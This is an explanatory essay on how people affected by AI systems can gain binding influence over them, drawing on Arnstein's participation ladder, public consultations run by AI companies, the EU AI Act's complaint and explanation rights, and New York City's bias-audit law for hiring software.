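# How affected people can gain binding influence over AI systems: audits, regulatory procedures and enforceable participation rights

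## Why consultation about AI rarely binds anyone

Public participation in artificial intelligence means asking people outside the organisations that make and use AI systems how those systems should work, or whether anyone should use them at all. Companies and governments do this through surveys, workshops, comment periods and online forums. The organisation that asks may be a developer, which builds an AI system, or a deployer, which uses one on people, as an employer does when it buys software to rank job applicants. Affected parties are all those whose lives, work or rights the system changes, even if they never use it. They include rejected job applicants and drivers whose number plates a police camera reads.

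Usually, the developer or deployer of an AI system invites comments, reads them, and then decides. It may follow the advice but doesn't have to, and the people who gave the advice can do little if it doesn't. Binding influence, or leverage, is the power to change, delay or stop a decision about an AI system even when the developer or deployer objects. Affected parties can get some of this power from legal arrangements such as mandatory outside audits, staff-elected works councils that can block new software, union contracts, local votes and lawsuits, though how well these work varies a great deal.

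### Arnstein's ladder and the AI projects on it

The standard vocabulary for participation comes from American city planning. In *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) defined participation as a redistribution of power and sorted the participation schemes of three federal programmes onto eight rungs, according to how much power citizens had over the outcome. She had been chief adviser on citizen participation for one of these programmes, the Model Cities programme for poor neighbourhoods.

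On the two lowest rungs of Arnstein's ladder, manipulation and therapy, officials put residents on committees to win their support or correct their attitudes. Arnstein grouped the next three rungs, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism. On these rungs people can get information, speak and even advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens begin to hold real power at the sixth rung, partnership, where they can negotiate trade-offs with officials. On the top two rungs, delegated power and citizen control, they have most of the seats or run the programme themselves.

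Arnstein's examples show how consultation can go wrong even when nobody lies. In repeated surveys, poor mothers said they most wanted a small playground. Most of them did not know what else they could ask for, and Arnstein suspected they would have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free prepaid health insurance was possible. In Providence, Rhode Island, a city plan for a neighbourhood that was half black and half white put four of six playgrounds in the white district. When several black representatives pointed this out, an official replied with a technical explanation of land costs that most of the residents could not follow, and the residents endorsed the plan.

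Arnstein called the ladder a simplification. Real programmes might need 150 rungs, she wrote, and neither officials nor residents form a single bloc.

More than fifty years later, most AI projects stand at about the fourth rung. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) examines 80 research papers that used participatory methods to design an AI system, and draws on interviews with 12 of the researchers. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface, such as how the system explains its output. Only eight let them shape the system's scope and purpose, and eight gave them a say over the model itself, such as the features it uses, the objective it optimises or the threshold it uses to classify cases. None let participants rule out AI. Project leads chose the participants in 74 of the 80. Of the 68 projects that gathered people's preferences through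 surveys, interviews and similar methods, 57 engaged them only once.

The zero has limits as evidence. Delgado and colleagues looked for papers that describe the design of an AI system, so a project in which residents persuaded a city not to buy one is unlikely to have been included. Research papers are also weak evidence of how a welfare office or a retailer consults people before it installs a product. But the interviews support the same conclusion. Researchers in industry, universities and public agencies said their organisations often allowed discussion of how to deploy AI but not of whether to deploy it. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours, which the researcher considered better than nothing.

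Critics call it participation-washing when an organisation uses consultation to make a decision look legitimate although the consultation could not have changed it. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) cites this criticism in work by Sloane and colleagues, who objected to projects that extract labour and knowledge from communities, and by Birhane and colleagues, who compared the practice with colonial rulers' co-opting of local authority. The label does not fit an organisation that sincerely wants advice and takes some of it, but has no obligation to its advisers. The best-known consultations by AI companies look more like this second kind.

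### What AI companies did with the answers

In May 2023 OpenAI announced a programme to fund experiments in public rule-making for AI. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), ten teams out of nearly 1,000 applicants received $100,000 each. Many teams found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, which skews any result that relies on them. One team's process produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that each won more than 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike, so ordinary people could agree on usable rules even on a divisive subject. OpenAI promised to form a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for feeding public input into its models, but it did not say when that input would prevail over the company's own view.

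OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the next large step, a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries on the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Each participant ranked four ready-made answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected and explained the rankings, but did not review the Spec itself. An AI model then ranked the same answers by the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, a researcher or another AI model drafted amendments to the Spec. Internal reviewers adopted some of these, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI did not check with participants that the drafts matched what they had meant.

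According to a secondary summary by LLMBase, OpenAI declined two changes that participants supported: more tailored political content and erotica for adults. One concern OpenAI gave for its review was that permissive rules might enable mass political manipulation, a danger that nobody can see by ranking single answers. This concern is serious, but participants never had the chance to weigh it and had no way to contest it.

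By 2026 the survey answers had also become research material. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released a dataset of roughly 15,000 criteria for good and bad answers to 986 prompts, with a notice that the criteria represent the views of the people surveyed and not of OpenAI. Two months later, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explained who decides what the Spec contains. Any employee may propose a change, staff from across the company approve the final text, and public feedback is one source of ideas among several. OpenAI credits many past changes to such feedback, but it accepts or refuses each suggestion as it sees fit.

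Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went further in one respect, because it trained a model on what people had told it. Anthropic's employees had compiled the "constitution" used to train Claude, a list of principles by which an AI model compares possible answers. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how in 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

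The organisers then had to turn this into something a model could train on, and Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, list their choices with unusual candour. Moderators cut the statements to 275. Among those they dropped was a demand that the AI report illegal activity, which the training method could not deliver. Software sorted the voters into two opinion groups, and the researchers gave each statement *s* a score for "group-aware consensus":

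GAC(*s*) = ∏ P(agree | *g*, *s*), multiplied over all groups *g*

To score a statement, the researchers estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree with it, then multiplied these probabilities together. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A statement that one group firmly rejects gets a low score even if it is popular overall, which protects small groups from large ones. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution, so the length of the company's document determined how much of the public's list was kept. The cut-off was 0.723, which the statement in the example would just have missed. The researchers then reworded every statement as an instruction to the model.

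Huang and colleagues compared a model trained on the public's constitution with one trained on Anthropic's. The two did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the public version showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard benchmark. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. But Anthropic had presented the exercise as exploratory and had not committed to adopting anything. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of the public's clauses was used to train a model that Anthropic deployed.

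Meta, the owner of Facebook, has held Community Forums on AI whose members are meant to represent the public. According to Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked at Meta, these forums inform its policies and product decisions but do not bind the company. Meta's Oversight Board, a panel that reviews the removal of posts, makes binding rulings on individual posts, but its wider policy opinions are only advice. However, Meta did not design the board to be democratically representative.

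### Measuring how much power changes hands

Ovadya and colleagues devised the Democracy Levels, a scale for comparing such exercises by how much of a decision an organisation has handed to a public process. They modelled it on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the public process does | What the organisation keeps |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The whole decision |
| L1 | Gives advice | The choice of when to ask, what to ask and what to accept |
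| L2 | Writes a complete decision that takes effect by default | A veto or a power to amend, under a procedure or criteria known in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The choice of when to start a process, and on what subject |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions, and begins automatically under agreed conditions | Control over how the process works |
| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes run | No control within the agreed field |

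By this measure, Anthropic's experiment and Meta's forums arguably reached L1. OpenAI's survey, which Ovadya and colleagues do not rate, belongs there too. The steps between levels are smaller than they may look. The same Anthropic exercise could have counted as L2 if the company had set its criteria for accepting or rejecting the public's principles beforehand, and as L3 if it had made a binding promise to adopt them.

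A high level does not guarantee a good decision. A badly informed or unrepresentative panel with binding power could do real damage, so Ovadya and colleagues assess the quality of the process separately. They also ask whether the organisation can legally bind itself, which deserves more weight than one line in a long checklist. A company that promises to obey a citizens' panel nominally reaches L3, but the panel is only advisory if nobody can take the company to court for breaking that promise.

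Ovadya and colleagues expect companies to move up the scale partly out of self-interest, since a democratic process may harm them less than forced compliance or the loss of public trust. But none of the three companies' consultations on AI went beyond advice. In *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues complain that technology companies use the language of democracy without considering how best to ensure collective governance.

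### The argument that participation needs teeth

Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that advice is not enough, even if the company listens. They draw on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one person dominates another by having arbitrary power over them, even without abusing it. Power is arbitrary when its use depends on the holder's will alone. The subjects of a kindly dictator may live well, but they have no guarantee that he will treat them as well next year, and this leaves them open to abuse.

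The same argument applies to AI. Decision-support software affects who receives a welfare payment, and recommender systems affect what people see. Developers and deployers have power over these people because their design choices determine how the systems treat them. When they invite participation voluntarily, they also choose whom to invite, which suggestions count as relevant and when to stop listening. Participants cannot make anyone act on their advice, and people who were not invited cannot insist on joining. Consultation therefore leaves the developer's discretion as wide as before, and the relationship is still one of domination, though milder than a dictator's. Only a rule that the developer cannot waive would change this. Maas and Moreno Inglés call such rules "participation teeth" and suggest, for example, a legally required independent officer for participation. They expect voluntary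 schemes to have the same problem as voluntary ethics codes, where each company does best by not complying even though all would gain if all complied.

The argument is sound where nothing else restrains power. But strikes, departing customers and bad press often restrain companies, so some have less discretion than Maas and Moreno Inglés suppose, even without a law on participation. The argument does hold for welfare claimants and job applicants, who can rarely opt out of the system that assesses them. A law may also shift discretion instead of removing it. If a statute requires consultation "where appropriate", the developer decides what is appropriate. If only a regulator can enforce the statute, affected parties depend on the regulator's will instead of the developer's.

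Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, doubts that AI calls for broader participation. He raises five objections, the first being that the grounds for it are weak. As Maas and Moreno Inglés summarise his reasoning, participation takes time and money and may lead to worse-informed decisions. These drawbacks can be justified where there is coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives or involvement in a shared system of cooperation. He argues that AI adds none of these. It coerces only where coercion already exists, as in the courts and public administration, and its pervasive effects come from underlying social structures. Himmelreich still favours deliberation about AI governance and wants to repair existing democratic institutions.

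Maas and Moreno Inglés concede the costs and would involve representatives of the affected groups rather than everybody, but they dispute the other objections. They argue that AI is now so embedded in medicine, finance and the courts that people in modern societies cannot opt out of it, which is coercion in a broader sense. They also argue that the effects cannot be attributed to society alone, because a designer who decides what counts as a "fair" result also decides how the system treats particular groups.

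The reply on design is stronger than the reply on coercion, which stretches the word until electricity and bookkeeping count as coercive too. Maas and Moreno Inglés also concede that a single AI application, looked at alone, may create no new coercion. Himmelreich is right on that narrow point, but it does little to weaken the case for binding influence. If a welfare agency already coerces people, they have a claim to a say in how it treats them, and that claim extends to the software it buys. Domination also requires only discretion over people, so it can exist without new coercion. Himmelreich's point about cost is stronger against bringing large numbers of people into the design of every system than against a right to sue or to block a particular purchase, which costs little until somebody uses it.

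Ovadya and colleagues see a stronger case for sharing power when a decision burdens third parties, when those people cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense. A filter for job applications fits that description far better than a chatbot's tone of voice. The wider dispute over democratizing AI continues. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions.

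### Six questions for every arrangement

Laws can make participation binding in very different ways, and the following sections ask the same six questions about each. The list does not come from any of the works above, though several of the questions grow out of their arguments and examples. A good answer to one question may be worth little without good answers to the others. For instance, a right to sue does nothing for an applicant who never finds out that software rejected her.

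1. Who can start the process? OpenAI alone decided to hold its 2025 survey and chose the subject. An arrangement gives more leverage if affected parties can set it going themselves, or if it begins automatically when a developer or deployer takes a certain step.

2. What may affected parties learn? The mothers in Arnstein's example could not ask for insurance they had never heard of. People may need to read a third-party audit, in which an outside body examines a system or its maker against stated criteria, or an impact assessment, a written study of whom the system may harm and how. Many laws require such documents, and it makes a large difference whether the public can see them.

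3. Does the decision wait? Lawyers speak of suspensive effect when nobody may carry out a decision until a procedure or challenge has finished. Without it, a deployer can install the system while people are still objecting to it, and by the time they win, its staff may have come to rely on it.

4. Who may enforce the rule? Sometimes only a public authority can. A private right of action allows individuals to sue over a violation without waiting for one, but they also need standing, the legal entitlement to bring that particular complaint.

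5. What remedy follows? A court or regulator might order the deployer to switch the system off, compensate the people it harmed, pay a fine to the state or merely redo its paperwork. An organisation can treat a small fine as a running cost.

6. Who pays? Himmelreich is right that participation is expensive, and somebody has to bear the expense. Arnstein describes neighbourhood representatives who signed up for a new service centre without technical advisers of their own, and who discovered only after the opening ceremony that it made their problems worse. If affected parties must hire their own lawyer and their own statistician, many will never use the rights they have.

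## What the EU AI Act gives affected people

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a European Union law that applies in all 27 member states. It bans some uses of AI and sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety parts of regulated products covered by Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. Annex III lists the others by purpose, and most of them assess people, for example by ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers, marking exams or helping officials decide who receives welfare. Most duties fall on the developer, which the Act calls the provider, or on the deployer.

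Affected people get information, a right to complain and a right to an explanation. But no article requires a developer or deployer to ask for their views before using a high-risk system on them, and most of the high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027.

### Participation in the recitals

The Act has 180 recitals followed by 113 articles. The articles are the binding rules, and the recitals give the legislators' reasons for them. A court may use a recital to interpret an unclear article, but nobody breaks the law by ignoring a recital alone. Legislators sometimes put an idea into a recital because they could not agree to make it a rule, so the recitals are a good place to look for forms of participation that someone wanted but that did not become binding.

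*Participatory AI and the EU AI Act* (Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues, 2025) searched the Act's 180 recitals for 15 words and word stems, including "stakeholder", "affected" and "consult", and found at least one in 101 of them. The researchers kept only recitals about dealings between a developer or deployer and the people who use a system or are subject to it. A recital also had to describe something an organisation could do, or name who should take part, so a general call for "human centric" AI did not count. Twelve recitals met both criteria. The researchers also read the 79 recitals without a keyword, in case the search had missed something, and added none.

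Two researchers separately coded the twelve recitals for who should involve whom, in what, how, when and why. They compared their coding, coded all twelve again and looked at the results alongside the matching articles. Eight recitals recommend informing people, five recommend consulting or involving them (one recital does both), and none recommends sharing the decision with them.

Most of the recitals' language on informing affected people also appears in the Act's articles, but the language on consulting them does not. Under Recital 65, developers should involve experts and outside stakeholders "when relevant" as they choose measures against risk. Article 9, the binding rule on risk management, requires developers to consider whether a system may harm children or other vulnerable groups, but lets them do so without consulting anyone from those groups. Similarly, in the European Commission's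 text of *Recital 96*, deployers assessing a system's impact "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of the groups likely to be affected. Article 27, which creates the duty to assess, contains no such suggestion. Ullstein and colleagues found only one article that explicitly suggests stakeholder participation, Article 95, which covers voluntary codes of conduct.

This is a strong result because the researchers defined participation broadly enough to include being informed, which Arnstein placed among the token rungs of her ladder. They left out public involvement in writing and enforcing the Act's rules, and they studied the 2024 text. But the 2026 amendments did not change Article 9, and they changed Articles 27 and 95 only in ways that make compliance easier.

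Ullstein and colleagues also found 29 passages in the duties for high-risk systems where outsiders could supply knowledge that a company lacks. Affected people might, for example, foresee a misuse that engineers had not considered or notice who is missing from the training data. A willing company could base a good deal of participation on these passages, but any company can meet all of these duties with its own staff.

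### Impact assessments and "where appropriate"

A right to be consulted would fit most naturally in Article 27, which requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use an Annex III system. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 27*, the duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of systems that assess creditworthiness or price life or health insurance. A city that buys software to assess welfare claims must therefore write an assessment, but a supermarket chain that buys software to rank job applicants does not have to.

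The deployer describes how it will use the system, how long and how often it will do so, which groups the system is likely to affect, and what harm they might suffer. It also sets out its arrangements for human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. It can reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case, or one the developer made.

After an organisation completes the fundamental rights impact assessment required by Article 27, it sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products comply with EU law. It does not have to wait for approval. Public bodies must also register their use of the system in an EU database, with a summary of the findings, and much of that database will be open to the public. But Article 27 gives the groups named in the assessment no right to comment on it or contest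 it.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law, goes slightly further. It requires an impact assessment when an organisation plans to process personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. Under Article 35(9), the organisation "shall seek the views of data subjects or their representatives", but only "where appropriate". The word "shall" makes this a duty, unlike the "could" in Recital 96 of the AI Act, but "where appropriate" leaves the organisation much discretion over whether to seek those views. It may also reject the views it receives.

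In 2017, European data protection authorities tried to narrow that discretion with guidelines that advise organisations to record their reasons for not seeking people's views or for going against them. The GDPR does not require anyone to publish these assessments, so outsiders can rarely see whether an organisation consulted people or changed anything as a result. Article 35(9) imposes a legal duty to consult, but there is very little public evidence that it has given anyone influence.

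Since July 2026 the AI Act has allowed deployers to copy parts of their GDPR assessment into the fundamental rights assessment that Article 27 requires, or to cross-refer to them. If affected people's opinions ever reach the fundamental rights assessment, they may well come through the GDPR.

### What deployers must tell people

The advantage of the information duties over the other rights is that nobody has to ask for the information. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, an employer, public or private, must inform the affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. The rule sets no minimum notice period and gives workers no right to a reply, so an employer could announce the software on Friday and start using it on Monday.

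Workers may have stronger rights under other laws or agreements. *Recital 92*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, shows that legislators left existing EU and national duties to inform or consult staff in place and meant Article 26 to require notice where those duties do not apply. The Act also lets member states pass laws that favour workers more, and lets unions and employers agree better terms, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Whether German or French staff can delay a new system therefore depends on their works councils and national law. For couriers and drivers, it also depends partly on a separate EU directive on platform work.

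Under Article 26, deployers must also tell people, including those outside the firm, when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. That would solve the problem of the job applicant who never learns that software rejected her. But Ullstein and colleagues point out that Recital 93 only recommends telling people about their right to an explanation, and the articles do not require it. An applicant may therefore learn that software assessed her and still not know that she can ask how.

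Article 50 contains another set of information duties, which apply to AI systems whatever their level of risk. Since 2 August 2026, developers of chatbots and similar systems have had to make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). Article 50 also requires deepfakes to be labelled. These rules help people who are talking to an AI system, but they do little for people whose applications are read by one.

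A deployer that has reason to think normal use of a high-risk system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights must also stop using it and alert the developer and the authority. Of the deployer's duties, this one comes closest to delaying a decision, but it depends on the deployer's own judgement. Affected people can report a danger, but their report does not suspend the system's use or its decisions.

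### The right to complain

Article 85 is open to more people than any other right in the Act. Any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that complainants need no specific interest in the case. A rejected applicant, a union, a charity or a journalist can all complain without proving personal harm. The complaint can be about a developer or a deployer.

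Article 85 places few duties on the authority that receives a complaint. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, the authority must take complaints "into account" in its market surveillance and handle them under its own procedures. The article sets no deadline and does not oblige the authority to investigate or to give the complainant a reasoned answer. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a data protection authority must tell complainants what has happened to their case, and they can go to court if they hear nothing for three months.

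For some systems, people complain to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. The 2026 amendments gave it sole authority over most systems whose developer also made the general-purpose model they run on, and over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. That authority covers developers, while national authorities still supervise most deployers. Someone with a grievance about a chatbot-based hiring tool might therefore have to complain to the AI Office about the company that built it and to a national authority about the employer that used it.

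The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system, impose fines and have a system withdrawn from the market. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it "may" use its powers after a complaint. When a national authority asks it to act, the Office must answer within four months and give reasons if it declines, but it has no such duty to individual complainants.

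The complainant also has no defined role in the proceedings that follow. The company under investigation may see the file, subject to limits, and may offer commitments that end the case if the AI Office accepts them. The AI Office must publish such decisions, so the complainant can at least read the outcome. Any fine goes into the EU budget. Affected people cannot force the AI Office to open an investigation, but they do not have to pay for lawyers and technical experts, because the AI Office uses its own staff and can recover its costs from a company that broke the rules.

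*Recital 170*, in the European Commission's text, gives the legislators' reason for stopping there, which is that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" for people whom AI systems harm. That is true of some harms, such as discrimination in hiring, which people can challenge in court under other laws. It is less convincing for the duties that the AI Act itself created. If a city skips its impact assessment, the people the assessment should have considered may have no grounds to sue under existing law.

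The one collective route is the EU's system of representative actions, which covers a list of laws that includes the AI Act. It lets an approved consumer organisation sue a business on behalf of many consumers, asking a court to stop an infringement and, in suitable cases, to order compensation. This gives borrowers and insurance buyers a way to have the Act enforced without relying on a regulator. It is of little use to job applicants and welfare claimants, who are usually not consumers in this sense.

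### The right to an explanation

The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives a person the right to demand from the deployer of an AI system "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer must have taken the decision on the basis of output from an Annex III system, excluding systems that run critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal effects on the person or affect her in a similarly significant way, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

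If a bank refuses a woman a loan after software gives her a low score, she can ask the bank how much the score counted and what the decision was mainly based on. She has no such right against the company that built the software, although that company may be the only one able to explain the score. If the bank refuses to answer, she can complain to an authority under Article 85, but no authority is involved before then.

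Article 86 also gives no right to a review, a correction or a new decision. For those, the woman needs another law, such as a ban on discrimination, and she can then use the explanation as evidence. BEUC, the European consumer federation that campaigned for Article 86, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable consumers to challenge AI decisions effectively.

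According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 will probably have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR already has an equivalent right and Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not provide one. That may be too pessimistic, because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions mainly concern decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Article 86 covers decisions that a person, such as a recruiter or an official, makes based on the system's output, which is how most hiring and welfare software works.

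### How the code for general-purpose models was written

The Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They can use a code of practice to show that they comply. Drafting this code could have let affected people influence the rules themselves, instead of reacting to one company's decision. Under Article 56, however, the AI Office may invite model developers to participate in drawing up a code, while civil society groups, academics and others "may support the process".

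The AI Office began drafting the code of practice for general-purpose AI in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants. Independent experts chaired four working groups and rewrote the text after each round of comments. The Commission published the final version in July 2025. Model developers could comment like other participants, but they also had separate workshops with the chairs. The Commission said this was because the code was mainly addressed to them. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, objected that this gave the largest technology companies privileged access to the drafters.

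The Commission had good reason to meet separately with those who must carry out the rules, because they know things about the rules that others do not. The same reasoning would justify separate meetings with the people the models affect, who have knowledge of their own. The chairs decided which comments to accept, and no participant outside the Commission could block the text. In Arnstein's terms this was consultation, conducted on a large scale and with better access for some participants.

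Winning every point in the drafting would still have brought limited leverage, because developers can decline to sign the code, as Meta did. The European Parliament and Council describe such codes as having "limited legal effect", and in 2026 they removed the Commission's power to give this one general validity through a formal legal act. The enforcement rules also favour businesses. Article 89 gives "downstream providers", the companies that build products on the models, a right to complain about model developers, but does not mention the people on whom those products are used.

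### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The table combines that law's dates with those in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Rule | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI; labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
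| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems for sexual deepfakes without consent and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Annex III systems: risk management, impact assessments, notice to workers and individuals | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

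The legislators explained the delay by saying that the technical standards developers were supposed to follow were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise them. That is a fair reason to postpone the rules on accuracy or data quality, which are hard to meet without a standard, but a poor one for postponing notice. An employer needs no technical standard to tell an applicant that software ranked her, but that duty is in the same part of the Act as the technical ones and was postponed with them.

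The delay also affects rights whose dates did not change. The right to complain has applied since August 2026, but for now people can use it only against breaches of rules already in force, such as the bans and the transparency duties. Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual on the website of Austria's social ministry, gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the right to an explanation, and the omnibus did not change that date. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk now start in December 2027. Until then, a bank asked for an explanation can plausibly reply that no system is legally classified as high-risk yet.

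Some smaller changes also weaken the position of affected people. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights must now go through the market surveillance authority to request documents kept under the Act, although they retain any direct powers they have under other laws. Companies no longer have to ensure that staff who operate AI understand it sufficiently, but only to take measures to support that understanding. However, the new ban on sexual deepfake systems helps affected people by giving those depicted a specific violation to complain about.

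The exemption for older systems may matter more than the postponement. If a high-risk system is on the market before its starting date under the high-risk rules, those rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private deployers have no such deadline. The exemption also covers every later copy of the same type and model. A company could start selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it for years, and applicants would get no notice and, on the most natural reading, no explanation. Developers update this kind of software often, so the exemption's reach depends heavily on what counts as a significant change.

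## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law gives job applicants a right to know that software is assessing them, similar to one that applicants in the EU will get under the AI Act in December 2027. It also requires employers to have an outside auditor test the software every year for racial and sex bias, and to publish the results. New York was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024). Researchers and state officials have since studied the law, and most of their findings are discouraging.

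### Which tools the law covers

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to give people a score, ranking, classification or recommendation. It applies only when an employer uses this output to "substantially assist or replace" its own judgement in hiring or promotion.

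The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors. The law therefore covers an employer that makes a software score its main criterion, but not one that buys the same software and gives the score the same weight as an interview and a writing test.

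The Department had consulted the public on its rules. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 46 comments from the last round, in January 2023. Thirteen came from civil society groups and twenty from software developers, hiring platforms, employment lawyers and audit firms, while labour unions were barely represented. Civil society groups repeatedly asked the Department to drop the "substantially assist" test, because they expected employers to use it to declare themselves exempt. Businesses wanted to keep the test, and the Department kept it. The Department could not delete the phrase, which was already in the statute, but it could have defined it more broadly.

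### What employers must do

An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on the jobs section of its website before using the tool, and keep the summary there for at least six months after the last use. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the Department does not approve auditors, so employers and vendors choose their own.

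Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them, and the notice must include which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a general notice on the employer's website is enough. Once that notice has been up for ten business days, the employer can use the tool to screen applicants for any job, including one advertised that day.

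The notice must also explain how to ask for an alternative selection process. The Department's rules don't require employers to provide one, although DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this as a right to opt out. Applicants with disabilities may have a right to an alternative under other laws.

The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use and each failure to give notice is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, but note that the law is unclear about whether to count violations by tool, by applicant or by job posting. The city's lawyers can also ask a court to order an employer to comply. Rejected applicants cannot sue under this law and do not receive the fines.

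### How an impact ratio works

Suppose 200 men and 180 women apply for a job, and the software selects 60 of the men and 36 of the women for an interview.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 60 | 60 ÷ 200 = 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 180 | 36 | 36 ÷ 180 = 20% | 20% ÷ 30% = 0.67 |

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Here women are selected at two thirds of the men's rate. The auditor also calculates the ratio for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex. The combinations matter because a tool can have acceptable ratios for women and for Black applicants and still reject Black women far more often than anyone else. The auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and does not have to examine age or disability.

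American employers usually judge these numbers by the four-fifths rule, a long-standing federal guideline. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. To reach 0.8 in the example, the software would have had to select 44 women, eight more than it did. The guideline is a rule of thumb and does not settle whether an employer has broken the law.

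Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. The auditor then finds the median score of all applicants and calculates what share of each group scored above it. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio is a perfect 1.00, even if the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants and nearly all of them are men. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that employers set their own cut-off scores and that the required statistics do not reflect how they use the tools. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) observes that the rules also leave open whether the auditor should test the software alone or the whole hiring process around it.

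Under Local Law 144, an employer can keep using a tool whose audit shows a ratio of 0.67, or even 0.10, because the law, in the Department's words, "does not require any specific actions based on the results of a bias audit". The Department's rules include a sample audit for an imaginary employer that uses software to score applicants for "culture fit". In it, 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women score above the median, which gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. The groups are tiny, with 16 men and 12 women, but even if there were thousands, the employer would only have to post the figures.

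The law requires an employer to wait for the audit and then the notice period before using the software, but then allows the employer to use it whatever the audit finds. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and an employer with an impact ratio of 0.33 may well be breaking one of them, but somebody has to bring that case separately.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students search the websites of 391 employers for the required audit reports and notices. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. After the researchers had checked the results and written to the employers, they had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

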